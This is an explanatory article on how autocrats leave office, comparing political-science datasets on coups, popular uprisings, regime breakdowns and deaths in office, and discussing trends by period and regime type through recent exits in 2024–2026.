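# How dictators lose power: what data on autocratic exits show about the check on autocrats

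## Leaders, regimes and exits: the terms and the datasets

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a system of government whose rulers do not owe their position to free and fair elections. Some dictators die of natural causes or hand power to a son. Their own officers, party colleagues, crowds in the capital or a foreign army force others out, and a few lose an election they had expected to win. Political scientists have recorded how almost every dictator since 1946 left office, and they use these records to study how long dictatorships last, why they collapse and what replaces them. The records also bear on the older question of who can check a ruler where courts and voters cannot.

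In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) found that members of the dictator's own regime carried out about two-thirds of unconstitutional removals, while popular uprisings accounted for about a tenth. These shares depend on who counts as a dictator, what counts as losing power, and whether a palace intrigue without soldiers is a coup. Researchers have answered these questions differently.

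### Leaders, regimes and spells

A leader exit occurs when an individual ruler leaves office. It may or may not bring down the regime. In this literature, a regime is the set of formal and informal rules that determine which group holds power and who can lead it. Regime breakdown is the end of those rules.

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a widely used dataset of regimes on this definition. They include informal rules because many autocracies hide their real rules behind a façade of democratic institutions. They count the Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua as one regime, regardless of changes to the electoral law or the president, and the Sandinista government that followed as another, although no democracy came in between. For each regime they identify a leadership group, the small set of people who actually make the most important decisions and whose support the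 ruler needs. They code a coup as a change of leader if it replaces one general with another from the same group, but as a regime breakdown if the new general brings a different ethnic group to power, even though the military rules before and after.

A government counts as autocratic unless its executive came to power in one of three ways: a direct, reasonably fair and competitive election in which at least a tenth of the whole population could vote; a vote by a body with at least 60 per cent of its members chosen in such elections; or constitutional succession to a democratically elected executive. An elected government becomes autocratic on the day it limits competition in later elections, for instance by arresting opposition politicians. Countries that hold competitive elections also count as autocratic if the military keeps a popular party off the ballot or dictates important policies.

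A leader can exit without the regime breaking down, as happened in Egypt in 1981. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, an officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group went on ruling by the same rules. In Iran in 1979, the ruler and the regime fell together. Mass protests drove out the Shah, and the clerics who seized power ended the monarchy, arrested most of his powerful officials who had stayed in the country, and set up a theocracy under a Supreme Leader. After Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, military and civilian elites who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

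The Egyptian outcome is the most common of these. Geddes and colleagues report that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War ended the regime, that more than half of regime breakdowns led to another autocracy, and that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore brought democracy. A dictator's departure is weak evidence that dictatorship is ending, since his own group is slightly more likely than not to supply the next ruler. On average, dictators held office for about seven years before their ouster, and regimes lasted about twice as long.

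A spell of autocracy is the run of consecutive years in which a country is not a democracy, however many regimes it includes. It usually lasts even longer than a regime. Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in Bolivia between 1964 and 1979, although serving or former officers governed throughout: an alliance of populist officers and civilian groups under General René Barrientos, a junta of senior commanders from 1969, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer, a former colonel, from 1971. The median regime in their data lasts 14 years, while the median spell lasts 23 or 28, depending on which of two common measures of democracy the researcher uses.

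Confusing regimes with spells can produce a wrong answer about what destabilises dictatorships. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded from data on spells that economic crises do not. Geddes and colleagues object that a spell doesn't end until democracy arrives, so the data show only that crises do not raise the odds of democratisation. If a crisis topples one dictatorship and another replaces it, the spell continues, and data on spells do not record the change.

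### What counts as a coup

Svolik starts with how individual leaders leave office. He calls an exit nonconstitutional if the ruler neither died naturally nor left by a route that the constitution lays down, whether an election, a vote of a politburo or junta, or a handover to an heir. He concentrates on these exits because in them the ruler most plausibly left against his will. He defines a regime insider as anyone from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, and a coup d'état as the forced removal of the ruler by insiders, with or without the army. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 therefore counts as a coup, as does the overthrow of Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah by army officers in 1966. A definition limited to removals by the armed forces would include only Nkrumah's overthrow.

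Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count coup attempts, whether or not they succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open move against the chief executive by soldiers or other elites inside the state. This excludes mass protests and rebellions, because the people behind them do not belong to the state, and self-coups, in which a sitting ruler seizes powers the constitution denies him. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. They sensibly include civilian plotters, because counting only soldiers would make coups look more successful than they are. It would miss attempts like that of the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia, who tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he lacked military support.

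Powell and Thyne call a coup attempt successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore count as failures. Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events merged from 14 earlier sources and, after checking and updating them, ended with 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 succeeded, and only those could appear in a list of exits.

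A successful coup, like any other exit, may or may not end the regime. In *Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built their Colpus dataset around this difference, separating leader reshuffling coups, which are meant to preserve the ruling coalition, from regime change coups, which are meant to alter it significantly. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) applies a similar distinction to autocracies between 1970 and 2006 and lists 78 successful coups, of which 40 reshuffled the leadership and 38 ended the regime. The reshuffles include Ben Ali's removal of Habib Bourguiba in Tunisia in 1987, and the regime changes include the fall of Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia in 1974. The appendix uses a stricter definition of who can carry out a coup than Powell and Thyne do, requiring at least one perpetrator to be a current member of the military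 or security forces.

Researchers who apply strict rules can still classify the same case differently. Powell and Thyne cite the 1994 assassination of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, as an example of a killing by people outside the government, which they therefore do not count as a coup. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* classifies his fall as a reshuffling coup.

### The main datasets

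The last two datasets that supply most of the evidence are Archigos and the Historical Regime Data. Archigos, which Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza compiled, covers the leaders of both democracies and autocracies and records when and how each one entered and left office. Version 4.1 has 3,409 observations, according to the documentation for the copy in peacesciencer, a statistical software package. The Historical Regime Data go back much further. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) use them to date more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states, colonies and semi-autonomous territories, to the day where possible, and sort their endings into 14 categories. The coders name one main process for each ending and may also name several, so a revolt followed by a military coup can appear under both headings.

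| Dataset | Unit | Years | What it counts as a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | Authoritarian leader | 1946–2008 | Forced removal of the leader by any regime insider, military or civilian |
| Archigos | Leader's spell in office | 1875–2015 | No single coup category at the top level; "irregular" exit is wider than a coup |
| Geddes and colleagues | Autocratic regime | 1946–2010 | A coup is one way for a regime to end; a coup within the leadership group is only a change of leader |
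| Powell and Thyne | Coup attempt | 1950 onwards, with regular updates | Illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the chief executive; a success if they hold power for seven days |
| Colpus, by Chin and colleagues | Coup | Since the Second World War | Separates leader reshuffling coups from regime change coups |
| Historical Regime Data, by Djuve and colleagues | Regime, democratic or autocratic | 1789–2016 | Separate categories for military coups, coups by other actors and self-coups, where they end a regime |

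These records are still changing. On their data page, Powell and Thyne entered a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 before its outcome was settled, and announced that larger updates in the following weeks would bring substantial revisions. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) documents a newer set of leader data for the period after 1789. Any count of coups or exits therefore needs a dataset version and an end date.

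### Iran in two codings

Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded it, and his son Mohammad Reza succeeded him. The Shah and a small circle of advisers he chose made the basic decisions. The handover from father to son was a leader exit within a continuing monarchy.

Djuve and colleagues split the same period at two points. They end the first regime in November 1941, after the Anglo-Soviet invasion, and the second in August 1953, when a CIA-backed coup overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq. They count the coup as a break because an elected prime minister had governed with real power before it, whereas the Shah ruled personally afterwards. They also separate out the weeks between the Shah's flight on 16 January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic on 1 April, during which a Regency Council tried to govern in his absence.

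The two teams hardly differ on what a regime is; Djuve and colleagues say their definition closely follows an earlier one by Geddes. They differ on how large a change in the rules must be before it counts. The case for treating Iran's 1953 coup as a break looks strong, because both definitions refer to the people who really shape policy, and the coup removed the most important of them. The case against is that the monarchy survived and the same family kept the throne. Neither reading is a mistake, but they give different histories. Up to and including the Shah's fall, Geddes and colleagues record one regime ending, by revolution, while Djuve and colleagues record three, by foreign intervention, coup and revolution. Across the country-years that both projects cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes.

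Counting leaders avoids some of this trouble, since it is easier to establish that a leader has left office than that an informal rule has lapsed. But someone still has to decide who the leader was. Powell and Thyne count Mosaddeq as Iran's chief executive in 1953, and they treat his overthrow as a coup because Iranians carried it out, with the CIA in a supporting role. According to Djuve and colleagues, Svolik's data also show a change of leader at that point, within one long authoritarian spell. Anyone who counts the Shah as the ruler throughout would record no change of leader in 1953.

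### Enforcers and the question of constraint

All these codings sort exits by the people or events that brought them about, not by whose cooperation the ruler had lost beforehand. Svolik argues that dictators rarely control enough resources to hold off every challenge alone, so they rule with allies such as traditional elites, prominent party members and the generals in charge of repression. Enforcers rank below these allies and are the soldiers, police and security agents who carry out a ruler's orders to use force. The enforcer check is the limit that a ruler's need for obedient enforcers places on him. It differs from the threat his allies pose, since a minister can plot against him without commanding any troops and a conscript who refuses to fire may have no wish to govern. A general may belong to both groups, which is one reason the two checks are hard to tell apart.

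Romania in December 1989 shows why some exits are hard to classify. After riots broke out in the town of Timișoara, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protest spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. He was executed after a summary military trial. Svolik reasonably describes this as a successful popular uprising, but it succeeded after the soldiers had stopped obeying orders, and a table that lists uprisings and coups separately has no category for that combination.

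The way dictators fall shows only part of what constrains them. The large share of removals by insiders suggests that a dictator has most to fear from the people around him. But a ruler is also constrained when he has to buy off his generals, or when he drops a plan because he doubts that his troops would carry it out. Data on exits don't record these constraints if he stays in office.

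## How many dictators are removed by insiders

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could not clearly establish how thirteen of them fell, so his breakdown covers the other 303.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 67.7% |
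| Popular uprising | 32 | 10.6% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 9.9% |
| Assassination | 20 | 6.6% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5.3% |

Insiders removed more than six leaders for every one who fell to a popular uprising. Adding the thirty who stepped down raises the public's share to about a fifth. This count is fairly generous to the public. In *svolik_leader*, a public copy of Svolik's leader data with a codebook, the category for those who stepped down covers leaders who left because of events that led to a transition to democracy, and such events need not include a crowd. On the other hand, some of the 205 insider removals took place during mass protests.

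Unlike Ceaușescu, most dictators in Svolik's count did not fall after losing a confrontation with the masses. Svolik argues that most would have fallen this way if dictatorship were mainly a struggle between a small elite and the population it rules, as much academic work had assumed. Influential models by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and by Carles Boix, had made a mass uprising the chief threat to the ruler. A defender of the older view could reply that pressure from below often makes elites turn on the ruler, and Svolik concedes in a footnote that some classic studies of democratic transitions describe elite defections this way. His table cannot settle the question because it records who removed the leader but not why they acted.

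The thirteen unclear cases make little difference. Insiders' share of all 316 exits would be 65% if they were responsible for none of those cases and 69% if they were responsible for all of them. Svolik's earlier count, published in 2009, put the share at just over 63%, according to Zhu's doctoral thesis on coups, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024). "About two-thirds" is therefore a safer summary than Svolik's "more than two-thirds".

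Rulers who barely governed are a more serious worry. A general who seizes power in March and loses it to another general in June counts as one insider removal, the same as a ruler whose colleagues oust him after twenty years. Such short-lived rulers are common. In *Dictators Who Dominate*, McGovern (2016) calculates from Svolik's data that the median dictator lasted three and a half years, or six years if leaders who served less than a year are excluded. Svolik repeated his count without these short-lived leaders, because inexperience or a weak hold on power may have made them easier to unseat. Coups still far outnumbered every other kind of nonconstitutional exit.

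Even without these leaders, a count of exits gives the most weight to countries where rulers changed often. The data file has 708 entries for 135 countries, and Haiti and Bolivia account for 49 of them. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century and left office only once. The 68% is therefore not the chance that insiders will overthrow the ruler of a typical dictatorship.

### The exits that the headline leaves out

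Svolik's 303 cases exclude every dictator who died of natural causes, lost an election, reached a term limit, retired or handed over power as arranged. Insiders therefore removed two-thirds of the dictators who were removed nonconstitutionally, which is a much smaller share of all dictators.

The data file, which includes the missing exits, records how the leader left office for 643 of its 708 entries. Nearly all the others are leaders who were still in office when the data end in December 2008. Of the 643 exits, 202 (31%) are coups. The book counts 205, a difference too small to matter here. Another 59 are exits by interim leaders, who took office for a stated temporary period and left when it ended. Excluding them raises the share of coups to 35%.

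*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein 2016), a study of succession rules in dictatorships, has similar findings. According to Zhu's summary, coups make up nearly one-third of all leadership exits in autocracies, and regular transitions just over one-fifth. The share of regular transitions is well below that in Svolik's data, where 39% of exits followed written or customary rules. Deaths may explain much of the gap. If Svolik's regular exits include all the rulers who died or fell ill, removing those leaves about 26%.

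| Exits used as the base | Number of exits | Insider removals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconstitutional, manner clear (Svolik's book) | 303 | 205 | 68% |
| All nonconstitutional (Svolik's book) | 316 | 205 | 65% |
| All exits coded irregular (Svolik's data file) | 390 | 202 | 52% |
| All exits except those of interim leaders (data file) | 584 | 202 | 35% |
| All exits (data file) | 643 | 202 | 31% |
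| All autocratic exits (Frantz and Stein, as Zhu reports them) | not given | not given | nearly one-third |

Insiders were responsible for 68% of the cases in which a dictator was forced out, and those removals make up 31% of all exits. Coups are the most common way dictators leave office even when all exits are counted. Natural death and illness come second with 86 cases, and no other category has more than the 59 interim exits, so defeat at the polls accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

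The direct count is a better measure of how many dictators insiders removed than an estimate built from fractions in the secondary literature. McGovern writes that roughly two-thirds of dictators lost power by nonconstitutional means and that insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) also puts the first fraction at about two-thirds. Multiplying the two fractions suggests that insiders removed about 45% of all dictators, far more than the direct count, but the fractions have different bases. The first seems to be a rounding of the 61% of classified exits that the data file codes as irregular (the row with 390 exits), while the second comes from the shorter list in Svolik's book. Svolik left interim leaders off that list, which probably explains most of the difference. The data file also has a separate category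 for exits through civil war, which the book's breakdown lacks.

### Rulers who die in office

It makes sense to exclude natural deaths from a study of forced exits, but they still help show how much a dictator has to fear from his colleagues, because in each case the colleagues had not removed him. In Svolik's data, 86 exits, or 13% of the total, were due to natural death or illness. Insiders ended more than twice as many periods of rule as these causes did.

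Some rulers who died in office had made themselves very hard to remove. Svolik argues that once a leader has taken so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, they will probably have nothing to do with his exit. Stalin died of a stroke after three decades in power. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign invasion and Muammar Gaddafi to an uprising. Deaths in office include many of the rulers whom insiders were least able to check, so leaving these deaths out of the count makes insiders look more effective than they were.

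Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to instability and that the status quo usually continues. One reason they give is that a natural death, unlike a coup or a departure agreed on by the elite, is not politically motivated. Nobody has to defeat the ruler's supporters to bring it about. Most deaths in office therefore remove the leader without ending the regime, so a list of regime endings would omit them.

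Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also counted the rulers who seemed likely to die in office next. Of about 55 dictators then in power, eleven were at least 70 and in declining health, among them Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who was 92, and Raúl Castro of Cuba, who was 85. Mugabe instead resigned in November 2017, within days of soldiers taking control of the capital and his party turning against him. Under Svolik's definitions, his exit would probably count as a removal by insiders, although his age had by then made the succession urgent.

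### Constitutional on paper

The line between a coup and a regular exit is less clear than it appears in the table. Svolik gives three examples of insiders removing a ruler, and two of them followed legal forms. When Brezhnev and his colleagues ousted Khrushchev in 1964, the party's Central Committee formally accepted his retirement on grounds of age and health. When Ben Ali, then prime minister, replaced Bourguiba in 1987, he produced a medical report declaring the president unfit and took over under an article of the Tunisian constitution. A coder relying on the official documents could have recorded the first as a vote by a ruling body and the second as an exit through illness.

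Svolik is right to call both of them coups, since neither man wanted to go. His codebook defines a coup as the removal of a leader by a conspiracy that uses or threatens force. In a "consensus" exit, a collective decides that the leader should leave, typically at the end of his term in a communist state or a military junta. To tell them apart, the coder has to judge how free the leader was to refuse. Some exits coded as consensus or resignation were probably removals that the leader accepted quietly. If so, 31% understates how often insiders end a dictator's rule.

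Svolik also classifies a case as an uprising rather than a coup if military units revolted and the public took part on a mass scale. His count of coups is high even though it leaves out these cases, in which soldiers moved against the ruler.

### Insiders and soldiers

Svolik counts more than military takeovers as coups, so his 68% is not the share of dictators whom the army overthrew.

Counting only removals that involved soldiers would lower that figure, but how much depends on how many of the 205 they joined. Such removals would make up most of the 303 exits only if soldiers took part in at least 152 of the 205, or about three-quarters.

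A count of removals in which the military took part would not show who led them. It would include cases where a junta planned the whole operation, and it might include cases where a garrison commander agreed to stay in barracks while the politburo voted.

Soldiers also took part in exits that were not coups. In *svolik_leader*, the military overtly took part in 33% of all exits, or about 209, slightly more than the number of coups. Since some coups were purely civilian, some of the exits involving the military must belong to other categories, such as uprisings in which troops joined the crowd. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik for a higher figure, with the military involved in almost half of all leadership changes. They may be counting changes in which soldiers helped either to remove the old leader or to install the new one. The data file codes these separately, and the military took part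 in 39% of entries into office.

### The comparison with Archigos

The Archigos dataset provides a partial check. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, explains that the dataset lists the person who actually held power, whatever his title. It still counts Rafael Trujillo as the ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, for example, when someone else was formally president. The dataset sorts exits into four kinds: regular, irregular, direct removal by another state, and natural death, which includes illness and suicide. An exit is irregular if somebody removed the leader in breach of explicit rules and established conventions. Most such removals involved force or the threat of it and came from domestic opponents.

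Goemans and colleagues divide the irregular exits of leaders who fell after 1918 into categories that include popular protest, rebel forces, domestic military actors, a power struggle within the military, and assassination by a lone individual. No category covers civilian members of the regime specifically, so the data cannot be used to reproduce Svolik's category of insiders exactly. Archigos also covers democracies, so its irregular exits include leaders who were not dictators, such as Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile whom the military overthrew in 1973.

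Secondary accounts of the Archigos totals differ widely. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, gives 374 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, of which 246 (66%) were coups. An online text of Zhu's thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, gives only about 145 for the same years, more than half of them coups.

The larger total, 374, is much more credible. Zhu also splits the leaders by how they came to power. Of the 308 who entered office irregularly, 158 left irregularly, as did 213 of the 1,472 who entered by regular means. That makes 371, almost the full 374. The smaller total, 145, also fits poorly with Powell and Thyne's data, from which the online text itself cites 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. A dataset covering most of the same years could hardly contain only 145 irregular exits of every kind.

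On the larger total, the 66% for coups in Archigos is very close to Svolik's 68%. This is not an independent replication, because Svolik built his leader data on Archigos, with some changes, and the two counts share many judgements about who ruled and when. They also cover different sets of leaders and define a coup differently. The comparison does show that the two-thirds figure does not depend on Svolik's choice of categories.

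In Zhu's breakdown, about half of the leaders who came to power irregularly also left irregularly, compared with 14% of those who entered by the rules. A country that has had one coup is therefore more likely to add further cases to the count, as Haiti and Bolivia did.

### The finding that survives

Regime insiders, whether civilian or military, removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Insider removals made up about a third of all dictators' exits from office, more than any other kind. These figures are averages for the whole period, and coups became rarer after the Cold War.

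## How the pattern varies by period and type of regime

Military coups removed about half of all the autocrats who left office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than a tenth in the decade before 2014. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014) report both figures in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, using Svolik's data and their own additions up to 2012. The share of exits due to popular uprisings, which they call revolts, rose from 4% before the end of the Cold War to 12% after it, and was one in four between 2010 and 2012. Svolik's figure of two-thirds is an average over these very different periods.

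Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count coups as a share of all exits, so the drop from a half to a tenth does not show that Svolik's 68% has fallen. The nearest equivalent in his data is the 31% share, which lies between their two figures, as expected of an average. They also count only seizures of power by the military, not removals by civilian insiders.

Insiders can still remove dictators even as military coups become less common. In *The Foreign Policy Essay*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that elites also oust leaders through private decisions. They add that revolts have become more common than coups, but that insider removals of all kinds still outnumber revolts.

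The one-in-four figure rests on very few cases. The Arab uprisings brought down Ben Ali in Tunisia, Mubarak in Egypt, Gaddafi in Libya and Ali Abdullah Saleh in Yemen. If those four account for the whole quarter, only about sixteen autocrats left office in the three years, and one more or one fewer ousted by an uprising among them would have changed the share by about six percentage points.

### Explanations for the change

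Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give two reasons for the decline in coups. One is that military regimes became rarer, falling from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10% by 2014. Coups are the usual way to change the leader in such regimes, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare them to parliamentary votes of no confidence. In Argentina's 1966–1973 dictatorship, coups toppled two of the three leaders.

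A rough calculation suggests that this explains much of the decline, but not all. If every coup had taken place in a military regime, and military regimes had kept having coups at the old rate, cutting their share of autocracies from 38% to 10% would have cut the number of coups by almost three-quarters. With all other exits unchanged, coups would have fallen from half of exits to about a fifth. Even if military regimes had shrunk to 5% of autocracies, coups would still have made up about 12% of exits, which is more than Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found. Assuming that all coups took place in military regimes also overstates how much their explanation accounts for, because monarchies and party regimes had coups too.

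The explanation is also partly circular. Officers usually come to power through coups, so a fall in coups reduces the number of military regimes, which reduces coups further. Something else must have started the decline. Geddes and colleagues link the rise and fall of military regimes to the superpowers' support for friendly dictators during the Cold War.

The other reason is that Western governments began to suspend aid after coups, which made seizing power less rewarding. This is less convincing for coups against dictators because the policy, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe it, punishes people who bring down elected governments, and most dictators do not lead one. Their example is Egypt, where the army overthrew an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. The United States suspended military aid and partly resumed it within a year.

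Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the rise in uprisings largely to communication technology. A coup needs a handful of people, while an uprising needs tens of thousands, each of whom has to believe that others will come. Social media make it easier to coordinate, let people see how many others are discontented, and spread news of abuses that can set off a protest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz do not say that social media cause uprisings, and they point out that rulers use the same tools to track opponents.

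Part of the rise needs no such explanation, because every other kind of exit makes up a larger share of the total when coups become rarer. If 50 of 100 exits are coups and four are uprisings, removing coups until they make up a tenth of the remaining exits raises the uprisings' share from 4% to about 7%. The rest of the increase to 12% seems to reflect more frequent uprisings.

The longer record also weakens the case for technology as an explanation of the recent increase in uprisings that end regimes. In the Historical Regime Data, Djuve and colleagues find that such uprisings were most common around 1848 and in the 1920s, and that the recent increase has only brought them back to nearly those levels. Coups have also come in waves. They were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s, and rarer around 1800 and 1900. Breakdowns of all kinds cluster too. About a fifth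 of all regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year between 1880 and the First World War.

The peaks over these two centuries are too few and too irregularly spaced for anyone to predict the next one, although Djuve and colleagues call the patterns cyclical. Their data cover regime endings rather than leader exits, so they cannot confirm the percentages above. They are still a good reason not to assume that either trend will continue.

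The spread of multiparty elections among dictatorships after the Cold War also makes the decline in coups more puzzling. Djuve and colleagues find that poverty is strongly related to breakdown through uprisings, while a mix of democratic and autocratic features predicts breakdown through coups. Many dictatorships acquired this mix when they introduced multiparty elections, so on that pattern alone, coups should have become more common.

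### Military, party, personalist and royal rule

Geddes and colleagues classify dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. A party controls them in a dominant-party regime, and a royal family does in a monarchy. In a military regime, an officer rules but other officers can constrain him. A regime is personalist if one man has escaped such constraints, whether or not he is an officer. Idi Amin's Uganda counts as personalist because Amin, a general, shut most of the army out of decisions.

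The yearly rates below leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions. Coercion covers coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions, as opposed to elections and changes the ruling group makes to the rules.

| Type of regime | Leaders ousted per year | Regimes failing per year | Regime endings that involved coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | About 16–20% | About 13% | Under half |
| Personalist | Close to the rate of regime failure | Close to the rate of leader ouster | Over 80% |
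| Dominant-party | A little above monarchies | Well below the rate for leaders | Over 60% |
| Monarchy | About 5% | About 2% | Most |

If these risks stayed the same from year to year, half of all military rulers would be out of office within three or four years, and half of all monarchs within about fourteen. The figures for monarchies are based on few cases, since only twelve monarchies collapsed between 1946 and 2010.

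Military regimes have the highest turnover of leaders but end with the least coercion. Officers often remove one another, but when the military as a whole gives up power, it usually negotiates. Argentina again fits this pattern. After two internal coups, the third leader handed power to the winner of an election in 1973.

In personalist regimes, by contrast, the leader and the regime tend to fall together, and they usually have to be forced out. One reason is that a personalist ruler is more likely than a party leader to end up in exile, in prison or dead, so he has less to gain from negotiating.

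Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) add in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in one man's hands makes regimes led by soldiers last longer and regimes led by parties collapse sooner. A plausible explanation is that a strongman protects a junta from its own rivalries but weakens a party that could have survived without him. These are broad averages, and the conditions that allow one man to concentrate power may also explain how he loses it.

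The mix of regimes also changed. The proportion of personalist dictatorships rose steadily from 1946 to 2010, while military regimes, in which colleagues most readily replace the leader, became rarer from the 1980s. Some of the decline in coups may therefore have happened because allies became less able to remove dictators, not because dictators gave them less reason to try.

### The return of coups in Africa

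*Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov 2026) uses Powell and Thyne's data to count eleven successful coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten because it omits Chad, where generals installed Mahamat Déby in April 2021 after his father, President Idriss Déby, died of wounds from a battle with rebels. The generals bypassed the constitutional successor but did not unseat a sitting ruler.

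Yekple and Mitkov count 111 successful coups in Africa since 1950. There were 1.8 a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 a year over the previous seventy years. The recent wave is real, but it stands out partly because the years before it were quiet.

Coup plotters have also succeeded more often than before. Index on Censorship, citing Powell, lists five failed attempts in Africa between 2021 and 2023, including one in Sudan in 2023. allAfrica describes the December 2025 attempt in Benin as the fifth failure since 2020, so the two counts must differ on at least one case. On either count, roughly two in three attempts succeeded, compared with half of those worldwide between 1950 and 2010.

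Global totals vary far more between sources. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Its count of successful coups is almost twice the 245 in Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2024. A few extra years cannot explain a gap that large, so the two projects must be counting different kinds of events.

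Many of the rulers removed in the African coups were not clearly autocrats, so the coups do not simply reverse the trend Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found. Mohamed Bazoum of Niger had won an election in 2021. Alpha Condé was Guinea's first democratically elected president, though he later changed the constitution so he could run for a third term. The clearest autocrats among those removed were Ali Bongo of Gabon, whose family had ruled for 55 years, and Paul-Henri Damiba of Burkina Faso, who had himself seized power eight months earlier.

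The coups may nonetheless lead to more removals of autocrats, because they have brought back the kind of government in which coups are most common. By March 2026 none had restored civilian rule, and the elections in Chad and Gabon only kept the coup leaders in office. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers in Niger revolted against General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in the 2023 coup. They attacked the presidential palace, the airport and the state television station. The presidential guard and Russian paramilitaries defeated them within a day, according to allAfrica's *Afrique*.

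### Exits from 2024 to 2026

Seven well-known rulers whom at least some researchers would call autocrats were forced out, were killed or lost elections between January 2024 and December 2026.

| Ruler | Date | How the ruler lost office | Nearest category in Svolik's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh | August 2024 | Fled during mass protests | Popular uprising |
| Bashar al-Assad, Syria | December 2024 | Fled as rebels took the capital | Civil war (in the data file only) |
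| Andry Rajoelina, Madagascar | October 2025 | Soldiers took power after weeks of protest | Popular uprising; a coup in Powell and Thyne's data |
| Umaro Sissoco Embaló, Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Officers arrested him before election results came out | Coup, unless he arranged it |
| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | January 2026 | US forces seized him | Foreign intervention |
| Ali Khamenei, Iran | February 2026 | An Israeli air strike killed him | Foreign intervention or assassination |
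| Viktor Orbán, Hungary | April 2026 | Lost an election | Constitutional exit, if Hungary counts as an autocracy |

The table omits quieter departures, such as the death of Vietnam's party leader, Nguyen Phu Trong, in July 2024 and the retirement of Mozambique's president, Filipe Nyusi, when his second term ended in January 2025. Counting them would further lower coups' share of all exits.

Assad's fall fits Geddes and colleagues' category of regimes that end through insurgency better than it fits a coup or a popular uprising. Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group, reached Damascus less than two weeks after starting their offensive, and by then much of the army had stopped resisting. The civil war grew out of the protests of 2011, but thirteen years of fighting followed before an armed force took the capital.

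US forces attacked Caracas on 3 January 2026, captured Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Foreign intervention often destroys the regime as well as removing the ruler, as in Iraq in 2003. But in Venezuela the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and the ruling group at first stayed in place, so Maduro's removal did not cause a regime breakdown. The same happened in Iran, where the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor within ten days.

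Guinea-Bissau's case is hard to classify because President Embaló may have helped to plan his own removal. Officers seized power on 26 November 2025, a day before the electoral commission was due to announce the result of a disputed presidential election. General Horta N'Tam, who took over, had been close to Embaló in recent years, according to Vanguard's *G/Bissau military appoints general as strongman following coup* (2025). Salah Ben Hammou, a researcher on coups, says in Modern Ghana's *Guinea-Bissau coup* that many observers suspect Embaló of instigating or approving the takeover to prevent an opposition victory, but that no definitive evidence has emerged. If they are right, this was closer to a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne exclude. The junta was still in power a year later, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026).

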